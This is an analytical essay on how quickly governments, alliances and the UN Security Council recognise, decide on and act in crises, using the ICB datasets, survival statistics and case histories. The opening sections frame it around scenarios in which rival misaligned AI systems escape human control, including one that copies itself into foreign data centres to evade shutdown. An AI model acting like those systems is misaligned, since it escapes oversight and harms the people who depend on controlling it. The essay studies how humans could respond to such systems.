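# How Fast Governments and International Bodies Respond in Acute Crises, and Whether They Could Act on Openings Between Rival AI Systems

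## Response time, and why it matters if AI systems compete

Crisis response time is how long cabinets, central banks, armed forces, regulators and international bodies take to notice a fast-moving emergency, decide what to do and act. Historians, political scientists and epidemiologists have measured it for wars, financial panics and outbreaks, often to find out why help came late. If several powerful AI systems escaped human control and began to compete with one another, the competition might briefly give people a chance to regain control. The measurements from past crises also bear on whether human institutions could act before that chance passed.

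An AI system is misaligned when the goals it acts on differ from what the people who built it or rely on it want. Misalignment comes in degrees. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats alignment as the weight a system puts on human welfare, from zero to one. At zero, the system leaves resources to people only in exchange for something it needs from them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) assumes a weight of zero throughout. Misalignment contributes to the danger of loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Response time matters only when regaining control is still possible.

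In a unipolar AI outcome, one AI system, or one group acting as a unit, dominates. In a multipolar AI outcome, several powerful AI systems with different goals compete and none dominates. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds a strict condition to the multipolar case: no system can destroy or control another, and this remains true for a long time. Either outcome could be good or bad for people. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that many competing misaligned systems could exclude people from power as permanently as a single one could.

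Still, some writers think people could recover more easily from the multipolar case. Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam. Similarly, an AI system busy with its rivals might leave people alone long enough to rebuild some strength. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people to small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. Rival AI systems might also expose each other's plans, or need human help badly enough to bargain for it.

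Some of these benefits would not require anyone to act quickly. In Thompson's model, people can move from one AI system to a competitor, so each system takes less from them than a monopolist would, for as long as the competition lasts. Other benefits depend on people acting during an opening, a limited period in which a human action could succeed that would fail before or after it. Suppose one AI system gives a regulator proof that a rival has been copying itself into data centres abroad. The opening lasts a week, because no government would have agreed to shut those data centres down before the tip, and a week after it the rival has moved its copies elsewhere.

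Mohseni argues that competition among AI systems raises the human share only up to the value of what people still supply to them, and that this value falls to nothing as the systems stop needing people. The period before then would be an opening of perhaps years, and shorter openings of days or hours could occur within it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions the strategy of playing AI systems off against each other but sets it aside as difficult to formalise. Neither kind of opening has happened yet, so nobody has measured how long one lasts, but people can already measure how fast institutions respond.

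### Three stages and several clocks

*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025), an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, proposes a model with three stages: an organisation recognises a crisis, decides on measures and implements them. The article applies the model to the 2014 Ebola outbreak, but the stages describe a cabinet's or a central bank's response just as well.

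Recognition time runs from an event, or from its first detectable sign, until the people with authority to act know that it is a crisis. Decision time runs from that point until they settle on a course of action. Implementation time runs from the decision until the action takes effect. So:

response time = recognition time + decision time + implementation time

The model also adjusts for precision and obligation, roughly how specific a measure is and how firmly it binds. Without this adjustment, an organisation that issued a statement of concern within a day would look faster than one that took a week to agree on a binding order.

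In real crises, the stages overlap and repeat more than the sum suggests. For example, a ministry might send a team to investigate before the minister has decided anything, and officials might then reconsider what to do because of the team's findings. Analysts therefore have some choice about where one stage ends and the next begins, and two careful analysts can divide the same week differently.

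The split is still useful because it identifies deciding as a separate step, which plans for AI emergencies can easily overlook. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the steps of handling a loss of control as detection, verification, response and recovery, which is close to the sequence computer-security teams follow. Leaving out a decision step makes sense for a security team that already has the authority to disconnect a machine from the network, but less sense for a cabinet that must choose whether to cut off a country's data centres. Gruetzemacher does recognise that drastic measures against a hostile AI system would need authorisation at the level of national security, and also warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

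Officials can avoid a slow decision during a crisis by making it in advance. Stock market circuit breakers, for example, halt trading automatically when prices move beyond a preset limit, so they need almost no decision time on the day. Gruetzemacher recommends similar automatic cut-offs for accidental losses of control, but prefers deliberate escalation against an AI system that is actively working to defeat the response, which again requires time for decisions during the crisis.

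An invented case shows how much a response time depends on its starting point. A malicious program begins to spread through a country's hospital computers at 2 a.m. on Monday. At 2 p.m. that day, a technician reports something odd to the national cyber agency. The agency works out what is happening and tells the health minister at 8 p.m. on Tuesday. The minister orders every hospital to disconnect at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, and the last one disconnects at 2 p.m. that day.

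| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Program begins to spread | Last hospital disconnects | 60 hours |
| Technician's warning | Last hospital disconnects | 48 hours |
| Minister hears | Last hospital disconnects | 18 hours |
| Minister hears | Minister gives the order | 6 hours |

All four figures are accurate, but the minister will remember six hours and a hostile inquiry will count 60. Recognition took 42 of those 60 hours, so a minister who decided immediately would have saved only a tenth of the total. If the program could have been stopped only during its first day, the opening would have closed before the minister heard of it.

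The trigger, the act or event that leads decision-makers to perceive a crisis, was here the agency's call on Tuesday evening. Measuring response time from the trigger leaves out the time before it, which in this case was most of the delay.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they time relapses and deaths. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a primer for cancer researchers, stresses that a study should state which event it is timing and when observation starts and finishes. It also favours end-points that nobody can misclassify, such as death from any cause rather than death from a particular disease. For a government, a signed order or a closed stock exchange is such an end-point, unlike the moment when ministers "began to take the matter seriously".

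### What counts as a crisis

Any list of response times depends on which events its compiler counts as crises. Charles Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, an essay of the late 1960s, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals of the people who must decide, leaves them little time before the situation changes, and takes them by surprise. He meant all three as the decision-makers perceive them. If each is a scale with two extremes, the extremes combine into eight types of situation, only one of which is a crisis.

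Crises have short decision times partly by definition. Hermann puts a threatening surprise that leaves plenty of time into a separate class, the "innovative" situation. In one of his examples, Britain told the United States in February 1947 that it could no longer support Greece and would have to cut its help to Turkey. The American response took about fifteen weeks and culminated in the Marshall Plan. Another example is Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in July 1956, which Britain and France answered with an attack at the end of October. Most people would call both events crises, but a researcher who collects cases by Hermann's definition leaves them out, and may then report that governments in a crisis decide within days.

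The circularity is only partial, because the definition limits the time leaders believe they have, and leaders can misjudge that time or exceed it. President Truman committed American ground troops to Korea a little over four days after his first meeting on the invasion. President Kennedy proclaimed a blockade of Cuba a week after his first meeting on the Soviet missiles there. Hermann places both decisions near the short end of the time scale, because in both cases the Americans thought waiting would leave them in a much worse situation. How much of the available time a government uses still has to be measured.

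Hermann predicts that leaders facing a threat with little time to respond will decide faster if they expected it than if it surprised them, since they will probably have a plan ready. His example is the Berlin blockade of 1948. The American general Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift by early April, at least for American dependents, and when the Soviets began to stop traffic on June 24, he called for one to start the next day. Hermann offered his prediction as a hypothesis for others to test, and one example is only weak support. But it suggests that an opening between AI systems would be much harder for governments to handle if they had not planned for it.

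### Reading a set of response times

Most response times are short, but a few are very long. Suppose governments responded in five invented cases after 2, 5, 9, 24 and 720 hours. The median, or middle value, is 9 hours. The mean is 152 hours, more than six days, which is not close to any of the five, and the one case that took a month accounts for nearly all of it. Clark and colleagues say researchers seldom use the mean for survival times because those times are skewed in this way. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took. When the length of an opening is known, the share of cases that finish within it is more useful. For a 12-hour opening, that share is three of the five.

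The hazard rate is the chance that a response comes in the next unit of time, given that it has not come yet. If governments respond to 40 of 100 crises on the first day and 15 on the second, the hazard rate for the second day is 15 out of the remaining 60, or 25 per cent. How the rate changes over time is often more informative than any average. A steady rate means that a government that has already waited three days is as likely to respond in the next day as one whose crisis has just begun. A rising rate would fit pressure building until governments give in. A falling rate would fit attention shifting elsewhere, so that governments that do not respond early mostly do not respond at all.

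If a government that has not yet acted has a steady 10 per cent chance of doing so each hour, it has about a 47 per cent chance of acting within a six-hour opening and a 92 per cent chance within a day. If the hourly chance starts at 10 per cent and then falls, the extra hours add much less to its chance of acting.

A case is censored if the government had not responded by the time observation ended. If a researcher stops watching after 90 days without a response, we know only that the response time is longer than 90 days, and the government may never respond. Dropping the case or recording its response time as 90 days makes governments look faster than they are. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts a censored case among those still waiting until observation ends, then removes it without counting it as a response.

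Clark and colleagues say this remedy works only if the end of observation carries no information about what would have happened next. Crises often break that condition. For example, a city may fall while its allies are still debating whether to help, which ends the debate. It would be wrong to treat that case as though the allies might have acted the following week at the usual rate, because the city had already fallen. For openings, this outcome is the most important one to measure, because an institution that is still deliberating when the opening closes has failed, however soon it would have finished.

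Selection is harder to correct, because officials who never recognised a danger left no minutes or dated decisions to count. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, a 2024 checklist, warns of a related error called right truncation, in which a case enters the data only once its delay is over. Early in an outbreak, such data contain mostly short delays because the long ones have not finished. According to the checklist, researchers rarely handled problems of this kind correctly, and the resulting errors were large enough to affect many later uses of the estimates. Lists of political crises have a similar weakness when their compilers work backwards from responses, because they miss the crises that drew none.

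The bias can also make governments look worse than they are. A duty officer who dismisses a false alarm in ten minutes leaves little more record than a ministry that never noticed a real one. Official inquiries usually follow disasters, so they over-represent slow and muddled responses. The likely direction of the error depends on how a case came to be recorded.

It helps to use several kinds of evidence because each has different strengths and gaps. Statistical datasets of international crises cover enough cases to estimate a median or a hazard rate, but they tend to start timing at the trigger and to count in whole days. Tapes, minutes and inquiry reports let historians follow a single case stage by stage, sometimes hour by hour, but most cases with such detailed records are famous or catastrophic. Market records are time-stamped precisely enough to show what automatic rules do within seconds,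 but they reveal much less about how officials deliberated. AI incidents are the most relevant to whether governments could act on openings between rival AI systems, but there are few of them, and much of what outsiders know comes from the companies involved. Experimenters can fix the starting point exactly and count the groups that never reach a decision, but their participants don't face the stakes of a real national crisis.

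## What the datasets say about how fast states answer military threats

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project has collected data on military crises between states since 1975, and its dataset is the obvious place to look for a typical response time. Version 16, which is free to download, covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021. Because one event can confront several governments at once, the dataset has a separate entry for each state in each crisis, 1,131 "crisis actors" in all. For example, when three German battalions entered the demilitarised Rhineland on March 7, 1936, seven states, including Britain and Romania, each faced a crisis, so each has its own response time.

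*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003), the codebook for an earlier version of the ICB data, counts a state as in crisis when its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond and a high probability of becoming involved in fighting. This definition is looser than Hermann's because the time only has to be finite and the threat need not be a surprise. Brecher and Wilkenfeld list the nationalisation of the Suez Canal, which Hermann's definition leaves out, as the start of a crisis for Britain and France. The ICB data are therefore less likely to make governments look fast simply because of how a crisis is defined. But they cover only crises in which leaders expected they might have to fight, so they leave out most bank panics and epidemics.

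### How the ICB data measure response time

The variable for response time, TRGRESRA, is the number of days from when a state's leaders perceived the trigger to when they formulated their "major response". Coders look for the date of perception in diaries, memoirs and speeches. The major response is the action that best captures the main thrust of what the state did, such as the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. If coders can't find out when leaders formulated the response, they use the date on which the state carried it out.

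Coders count the day of the trigger as day 1, so a government that responds the same day scores 1 and one that responds the next day scores 2. A cabinet that learns of troop movements at 11 p.m. on Monday and orders a mobilisation two hours later, at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, scores 2. So does a cabinet that learns of them at 1 a.m. on Monday and gives the order 46 hours later, at 11 p.m. on Tuesday.

| Coded value | Midnights passed | Possible time from perception to response |
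|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Under 24 hours |
| 2 | 1 | Under 48 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 24 to 72 hours |
| 8 | 7 | 6 to 8 days |

These ranges assume that both dates are exact. When a date is missing, coders enter the closest approximation, and for some triggers they know only the month.

The larger omission is recognition time. In an example from Brecher and Wilkenfeld, a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba triggered a crisis for the United States on September 16, 1970. That is the date of the intelligence reports, which could only come after construction had begun. A government can score 1 whether its spies took three months or less than an hour to notice something. The health minister in the invented hospital case, who heard on Tuesday evening and gave the order early on Wednesday, would score 2, although the whole episode took 60 hours. TRGRESRA mostly measures decision time, but it includes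 some implementation time where coders had to use the later date.

Perception also determines which states appear in the data. A state that never noticed a threat is not recorded as a crisis actor, so the worst failures of recognition are missing. In an earlier version covering 1918 to 1994, Joseph Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 crises in which one side perceived a crisis and its adversary did not. Many of these adversaries may have been making the threats and had nothing to fear, but the data would not distinguish them from states that failed to notice a danger.

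Some states perceived a crisis and did nothing, which coders record as a type of major response called "no response-inaction". The codebook's example is Czechoslovakia on March 14, 1939, when Hitler told President Hácha that German troops had occupied one Czech town and stood ready all along the border, and Czechoslovakia surrendered. Hácha decided quickly to surrender, so the case should not be treated as censored, meaning still undecided when observation ended. A government whose ministers argued for weeks without agreeing might get the same code. The 2003 codebook has no rule for how many days to enter in either case. Anyone calculating an average response time would first have to separate the governments that chose not to act from those that never reached a decision.

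A published distribution of these response times is hard to find, although the data have been public for decades. The project's main volume, *A Study of Crisis* (1997), covers 895 state-level cases according to Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *Preface to the E-book* (2022), so any table in it would miss more than 200 that the project has added since. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) has twenty chapters on the data, and none of their titles concerns speed. There is therefore no median to quote, and famous cases are a poor basis for inferring one. A researcher with the file could compute a median in an afternoon. It would be harder to decide how to treat inaction, approximate dates, and allies whose response times are not independent because they consulted each other before responding to the same event.

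### Democracies and delay

Researchers have often used these pairs of triggers and responses to study what states do rather than how soon they do it. *Trigger-Response Transitions in Foreign Policy Crises, 1929-1985* (Wilkenfeld 1991) examines whether states respond in kind, for example by meeting violence with violence. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues 2024) also covers the challenger's reply to the response, in 300 crises. Under its theory, escalating quickly can convince an adversary that a state is strong and determined, but it can also make the adversary doubt that the state would keep a promise to de-escalate. A government that could act at once may therefore have a reason to hold back.

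*The democratic patience* (Kenealy 2025) studies delay directly, using nearly 950 cases of states in crisis. Among states that responded with violence, democracies were roughly 40 per cent less likely to respond at any given point in time. Kenealy presents this as the first support from a large number of cases for the centuries-old idea that democracies are slow to use force. Kenealy argues that all leaders in a crisis face trade-offs over when to respond, and that democratic institutions give leaders who are considering violence more domestic and international reasons to wait.

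That figure describes the hazard rate, and it is easy to misread as a response time 40 per cent longer. Suppose that a non-democracy that has not yet responded has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each day. A 40 per cent reduction gives a democracy a 6 per cent chance. If the daily chance is *h*, the share of states still waiting after *n* days is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The median is the value of *n* at which half are still waiting:

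median = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*)

This gives about 6.6 days for the non-democracies and 11.2 days for the democracies, so the median is 70 per cent longer.

| Days since the state's crisis began | Share responded, 10% a day | Share responded, 6% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 7 | 52% | 35% |
| 30 | 96% | 84% |

Only the ratio between the two rates comes from Kenealy, and the 10 per cent is invented. In this example, about half of the non-democracies and about a third of the democracies would act in time to use a one-week opening. Nearly all of both would miss a one-day opening, so whether a state was democratic would make little practical difference.

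The comparison covers only violent responses, so it doesn't imply that democracies are slow to recall an ambassador, impose sanctions or order a company to shut down its computers. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, a study of 188 countries, found that democracies imposed COVID-19 lockdowns sooner than autocracies did. Democracies may also get into different kinds of crises. If they fight far from home more often, they will need longer to move their forces, whatever their institutions.

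*International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* (Boyer and Trumbore 2000) examined whether states used violence and how much, but not when. Across the 895 ICB cases then available, it found that democracies and other states behaved much alike in the early stages of a crisis, with differences emerging only over the crisis as a whole. This does not necessarily contradict Kenealy, since a democracy could be just as likely as a dictatorship to answer with force and still take several days longer to do it.

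Kenealy's account also implies that a historical response time may be much longer than the government needed. A democratic leader who waits ten days because negotiations might succeed is choosing to wait, and might have responded sooner if force would work only during the first two days and the leader knew it. The ICB data don't distinguish governments that chose to wait from those that couldn't act sooner.

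### Coalitions and the length of a crisis

The ICB data also include two intervals that are easy to confuse with response time. One runs from when a state perceives the trigger to the end of the crisis, and the other from the state's major response to the end. Both can be much longer than the response time, since a state can mobilise on the second day of a crisis that lasts a year.

Chiba and Johnson's *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration* (2019) analyses how long 255 crises from 1946 to 2001 lasted, counting from the start of each crisis until the states involved perceived relations as back to normal. The crises lasted from 2 to 1,462 days, with a median of 70 and a mean of 146.

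Chiba and Johnson asked whether crises last longer when they involve a military coalition, meaning two or more states that together threaten to use force. The 54 crises with a coalition lasted 241 days on average, compared with 120 for the rest, but this raw difference could mislead in either direction. States might seek partners mainly for the hardest crises, which would have been long anyway, or potential partners might agree to join only the easy ones. Long crises also have more time to attract a coalition, so Chiba and Johnson split each crisis into phases with and without one, and counted toward the coalition only the days after it formed.

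They then estimated coalition formation and crisis length together, using the number of countries neighbouring each side. A state with many neighbours has more potential partners nearby. If neighbours affect the length of a crisis only by joining coalitions, comparing crises with many and few neighbours helps isolate the effect of coalitions. On this estimate, a crisis lasts about 12 days without a coalition and 296 days with one, a difference of 284 days with a 95 per cent interval from 163 to 488.

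The direction of this result is more secure than its size. Chiba and Johnson's simpler model, which treats coalition formation as independent of hidden causes, gives a similar difference of 256 days. But it predicts that a crisis without a coalition lasts 128 days, ten times as long as the main model predicts, so the estimated durations depend heavily on the correction for hidden causes. The assumption about neighbours is also open to doubt. A crisis in a crowded region may be harder to settle because more governments have something at stake, even if none of them joins a coalition, and some of the 284 days would then be due to the neighbours.

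None of this measures how fast coalitions respond, so adding 284 days to one state's response time would not give a coalition's. But Chiba and Johnson's explanation is relevant to response time. Partners have to bargain over what to demand, how far to escalate and who contributes what. After the Soviet Union demanded in 1958 that the West demilitarise West Berlin, the Western powers needed several rounds of negotiation to agree on a response. Those rounds were part of the decision time, and a government acting alone would not have needed them. Chiba and Johnson wanted to know when coalition partners began to bargain, but those dates are not readily available, partly because partners have reasons to keep their deliberations secret.

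### What happened between the trigger and the response

The ICB data record a state's first moves as one trigger and one major response. Suppose a foreign minister learns of a neighbour's troop movements on the 3rd, the army goes on alert on the 4th, and the president issues an ultimatum on the 9th. If coders treat the ultimatum as the major response, they record a response time of 7, even though the state took its first precaution within a day or so.

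Researchers can recover some of these steps from ICBe, a dataset of individual events within crises. Douglass and colleagues (2024, *Introducing ICBe*) built it from the narratives that the ICB project keeps for its cases. Coders went through 471 narratives sentence by sentence and marked up to three events per sentence, with the people or bodies involved, the place and the time. The dataset contains 18,783 events, or about 40 per crisis.

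The events include thoughts and speech as well as actions, so coders can record that a leader learned something on one date and ordered something on another. They can also distinguish national leaders from bureaucrats, and civilians from the military. In the invented case, a researcher could see that the minister knew first, the army moved next and the president acted last. With enough such sequences, researchers could find out whether armed forces usually take precautions before political leaders settle on a policy, or whether governments tend to stall at a particular step.

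The sequences can be no more complete or accurate than the narratives they were coded from. The ICB project's researchers wrote these as summaries of international crises, so a week of argument inside one ministry may take up half a sentence or be missing. If a narrative gives only the day of a decision, the sequence can't show the hour. People also disagree about how to code a sentence. When one expert applied a label, other experts applied the same one 65 per cent of the time, and among novices the figure was 31 per cent. The team kept only labels that at least one expert and a majority of either the experts or the novices had chosen, which raised agreement to 73 per cent. That is probably good enough for studying common patterns across hundreds of crises, but archives would be a better source for timing a particular decision.

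### Responses measured in minutes

A few conflicts have much finer records. Between 2007 and 2017, the United Nations logged casualties and weapons fired across the border between Israel and Gaza in five-minute intervals. *Timing is Everything* (Klinenberg, Berman and Klor, 2025) uses these logs to study how each side reacted to the other, treating each five-minute report as one attack. Attacks averaged about four a day, though about a quarter of days had none.

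Klinenberg and colleagues found that Israel and militants in Gaza each tended to respond within a day, measured from one side's attack to the other side's next attack. Israel took longer than a day 8 per cent of the time, and the militants 5 per cent. They also give average reaction times of about 40 minutes for Israel and 50 minutes for Gaza, but these cannot be true averages. If 8 per cent of Israel's responses took more than 24 hours, its mean must be at least 1.9 hours, even if all the others were instant. The same reasoning puts Gaza's mean at 1.2 hours or more.

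Another count in the same paper groups one side's successive attacks into a single "action" and finds an average of 0.65 days, nearly 16 hours, between actions. But it also includes zero-damage actions, added during long quiet periods to represent a choice not to respond, so it doesn't measure reaction time cleanly either. The finding that most gaps were shorter than a day is more reliable than any of the averages.

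Even that finding needs care, because an attack counts as a response whether or not anyone meant it as one. If each side attacked about twice a day at random, regardless of what the other did, it would still strike within 24 hours of the other's attacks about 86 per cent of the time. That is close to the observed 92 and 95 per cent, though the comparison is rough because real attacks came in clusters. Klinenberg and colleagues found that Israel inflicted more damage after more damaging Gazan actions, which suggests that Israel was responding to them. They found no clear relationship of that kind in the other direction.

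Still, armed forces in this position can plausibly respond within hours. They can recognise rocket fire almost immediately, without an intelligence assessment. The two sides had also exchanged fire thousands of times and already had weapons in place. A cabinet facing an unfamiliar threat would have none of these advantages.

Klinenberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with the errors that arise when researchers combine such events into daily totals. A common method, vector autoregression, predicts each day's violence from the violence of the days before. Applied to daily totals from Israel and Gaza, it suggests that Israel kept inflicting above-average damage for nearly 30 days after a Gazan attack. Yet 99 per cent of the violent episodes in the data lasted less than 30 days.

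To see how this could happen, Klinenberg and colleagues simulated conflicts in which each side reacted only to the other's most recent action. When the sides waited five days on average, the analysis of daily totals still found one side reacting to a single shock on 16 later days. In another example, one side did less damage after suffering more, but the daily estimates made it appear to escalate. For Israel and Gaza, most of the distortion came from actions that continued over several days, such as incursions and long barrages, and little came from the sides choosing when to strike.

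This error does not affect TRGRESRA, because it is a single interval for each state, not a series of daily totals. But it would affect a researcher who turned ICBe's events into daily counts and looked for delayed reactions. The researcher might conclude that governments respond over weeks when they had responded once, promptly, to the latest move.

### Openings shorter than a day

Daily data can still set an upper limit on how often states would have used a short opening. Suppose an opening lasts six hours from the moment leaders recognise it. If the dates are exact, a state that scored 3 or more on TRGRESRA took more than 24 hours to make its major response, too late for the opening. A state that scored 1 or 2 may or may not have been in time. If 50 of 100 states scored 3 or more, at least 50 and possibly all 100 would have missed the opening.

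This limit is generous, because leaders may need some of the six hours to notice the event that begins an opening, and they need more to carry out their decision. However, the major response may come after smaller steps, like the army's alert in the invented case, and a small step could be enough. If an opening only required an official to disconnect one data centre, a state could score 7 and still have acted in time.

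For openings shorter than a day, the limit is the same whether the opening lasts 20 hours or ten minutes, because any state that scored 1 or 2 could have acted within either. Dividing a daily hazard rate into hours does not help, because the ICB data do not show when in the day a state responded. A 10 per cent chance of responding on the first day becomes a 2.6 per cent chance within six hours if it is spread evenly over the day. But a government with standing orders might act in the first hour or not at all that day, which would make its six-hour chance the full 10 per cent. If a government's cabinet meets only in the evening and the warning comes in the morning, its six-hour chance would be zero.

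A proper tabulation of TRGRESRA would give a useful baseline for decision time in openings of a week or more, at least for familiar threats such as ultimatums and troop movements. For openings of a few hours, it matters more whether someone already has the authority to act before the cabinet meets, and the ICB data have no variable for that. They record how many political leaders took part in the major response, in bands of one to four, five to ten and more than ten. Comparing response times across those bands would at least show whether smaller groups decided in fewer days.

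## The UN Security Council, regional organisations and peacekeeping

A government can act as soon as its own leaders agree, but an international organisation has to wait for several governments to agree and then for some of them to supply money, equipment or troops. The United Nations (UN) Security Council has the most legal authority of any body in an emergency, and its decisions bind every UN member. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others elected for two-year terms by the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. The Council can meet within hours of an attack and sometimes condemns it the same day, but the troops it asks for usually take months to arrive.

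### One war's path through the Council

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases. France asked for an emergency meeting that morning, New York time, and the Council met in the afternoon. *Emergency Meeting on the Military Escalation in the Middle East* (2026), published that day by the monitoring group Security Council Report, describes a dispute over which agenda item to meet under. Bahrain wanted "The situation in the Middle East" and cited Iran's strikes. China and Russia wanted "Threats to international peace and security" and cited American and Israeli aggression. The United Kingdom, which held the Council's monthly presidency, chose the first.

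At the meeting, the UN Secretary-General and many countries urged both sides to stop, as Lederer and Amiri (2026) reported in *Israel, U.S. stiff-arm U.N. during emergency Security Council meeting*. Bahrain wrote to the Council on behalf of the Gulf states on February 28, but the Council did not adopt Resolution 2817 (2026), which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, until March 11. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained.

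In late March, Bahrain then opened talks on a draft resolution that would have let any state use force to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers. According to Ahram Online's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*, objections from France, Russia and China weakened the text and delayed the vote several times. Russia and China still vetoed it on April 7, 38 days into the war, so no state got a mandate and no troops went. At another emergency session after fighting resumed in late June, Bahrain's foreign minister said the country had been attacked 808 times since February. The minister told the Council that its resolutions mattered only if states implemented them, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026).

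The first meeting was quick because the rules make meetings easy to get. Under Chapter I of the Council's rules of procedure, the president must call one when any member asks. In practice, a president who senses disagreement may hold off, according to Binder and Golub's *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (2020). Members who object to a subject can ask for a vote on the agenda, but nine of the fifteen votes are enough to adopt it, and no permanent member can veto it. China and Russia voted against discussing Zimbabwe in July 2005 and Myanmar in September 2006, but the Council discussed both.

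A resolution on what to do also needs nine votes, but any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Abstaining does not block a resolution, which is how Resolution 2817 passed. No one person can act for the Council, whereas the head of the World Health Organization can declare a health emergency alone.

The rules also limit the gap between Council meetings, whatever their subject, to fourteen days. Binder and Golub instead describe this limit as the time a president has to call a meeting after a request. The limit rarely makes a difference, because the Council has met more than 200 times a year on average since 1990, by the count in Stojkovski's *The UN Security Council Through The Numbers* (2025). However, the United Nations record of the Council's practice lists two occasions between 2000 and 2003 when the Council missed the limit. A member that wants an urgent meeting can rely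 on the president's duty to call one, but has no guaranteed deadline.

### How long civil conflicts wait

Attacks by one state on another tend to reach the Council quickly, but civil conflicts can wait for years. Binder and Golub studied 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the end of 2016. They measured the time from when an episode became active, with at least 25 deaths a year, to the first formal Council meeting on that conflict. This measure excludes the time the Council then took to decide anything.

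Just under 30 per cent of the 276 episodes reached the Council's agenda, so the median episode never did. The others are censored because they ended, died down or were still waiting when observation stopped.

Binder and Golub give an average wait of just over three years for a conflict to reach the Security Council's agenda. They treated conflicts still waiting at the end of 2016 as though they had reached the agenda then, so the true average is longer. The waits of more than 27 years that they mention must also have been for conflicts still waiting, because they observed the Council for only 27 years.

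By their figures, about 80 episodes reached the Council's agenda over some 197,000 days of conflict. That gives a rough hazard rate of about 1 in 2,500 per day, or 14 per cent over a year. The real rate varied widely, because the Council took up many conflicts almost at once and left others for decades.

Libya was one of the conflicts the Security Council took up quickly. Binder and Golub say the Council met six days after the uprising had turned into armed conflict and rebels had taken Benghazi, which they date to February 26, 2011. That date must be a mistake, since the Council imposed sanctions on Libya that day and the rebels had taken Benghazi about six days earlier. On March 17 the Council authorised force to protect civilians, and French aircraft attacked two days later. The conflict in Uganda, by contrast, did not reach the Council's agenda until 2006, more than ten years after it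 began.

The interests of the permanent members explain much of the difference. When one of them bordered the country in conflict, the hazard rate was 80 per cent lower, which would reduce a 14 per cent chance of reaching the agenda within a year to about 3 per cent. When two or more permanent members were allied with the country, the rate was about 70 per cent lower. Binder and Golub conclude that permanent members try to keep the UN out of their spheres of influence. They infer this motive from the delays, but conflicts near Russia or China may also differ in ways the models do not account for.

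Civilian deaths and refugee flows also shortened the wait. An extra 212 civilian deaths in a year raised the rate by about 67 per cent, while refugees crossing borders raised it only after a few weeks. Elected members have no veto, but the rate more than tripled when four or more of them were allied with the country in conflict. Conflicts waited longer when the elected members' voting records in the General Assembly were further apart.

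The Council's average delay appears much longer when measured to its first resolution rather than its first meeting. Stojkovski cites a study by the International Peace Institute, a research organisation in New York, of civil wars between 1989 and 2006. The first resolution came after six months on average in Europe, seven years in Africa, twelve in the Americas and fifteen in Asia. Many of these wars had begun during the Cold War, when vetoes and rivalry paralysed the Council, and the averages include those years. Binder and Golub count such conflicts only from 1990, which helps explain their shorter average. The regional averages leave out 17 of the 44 wars because the Council never adopted a resolution on them.

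Sanctions and force need still more agreement. Whidden (2025), in *The Politics of Peace Enforcement*, counts only eight situations since 2005 where the Council authorised coercive measures against atrocities. Whidden argues that in almost all cases it does so only after more than 1,000 people have died, UN officials have called the violence an atrocity crime, and a regional organisation has asked for or endorsed intervention. The perpetrator must also lack an ally among the permanent members. If Whidden is right, the Council would struggle to act on an opening that closed before the harm became obvious.

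### Quick condemnations and slow deployments

Some of the Council's fastest responses came when no permanent member tried to block them. North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, and the Council called on it to withdraw the same day. Two days later, after President Truman had committed American air and naval forces, the Council recommended that UN members help repel the attack. The Soviet Union could have vetoed both resolutions, but it was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat.

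Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. The Council demanded a withdrawal that day and imposed a trade embargo on August 6. It did not authorise force until November 29, and it gave Iraq until January 15 to leave. The air campaign began on January 17. The delay was partly deliberate, because several governments wanted to give the embargo time to work. The coalition also needed months to assemble an army in Saudi Arabia.

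On September 12, 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, NATO invoked Article 5 of its treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The decision was conditional on the attack having come from abroad, and NATO announced on October 2 that this condition had been met. Two days later the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested. NATO surveillance aircraft were flying to the United States in the second week of October, after American and British forces had begun bombing Afghanistan outside NATO's command.

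The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when extremists began to massacre Tutsis after the president's plane was shot down on April 6, 1994. The Council responded on April 21 by cutting the force to 270. On May 17 it reversed itself and authorised 5,500, but in late July, after the genocide had ended, the force had only about a tenth of that number. France had troops ready, and they entered Rwanda on June 23, one day after the Council authorised a separate French operation.

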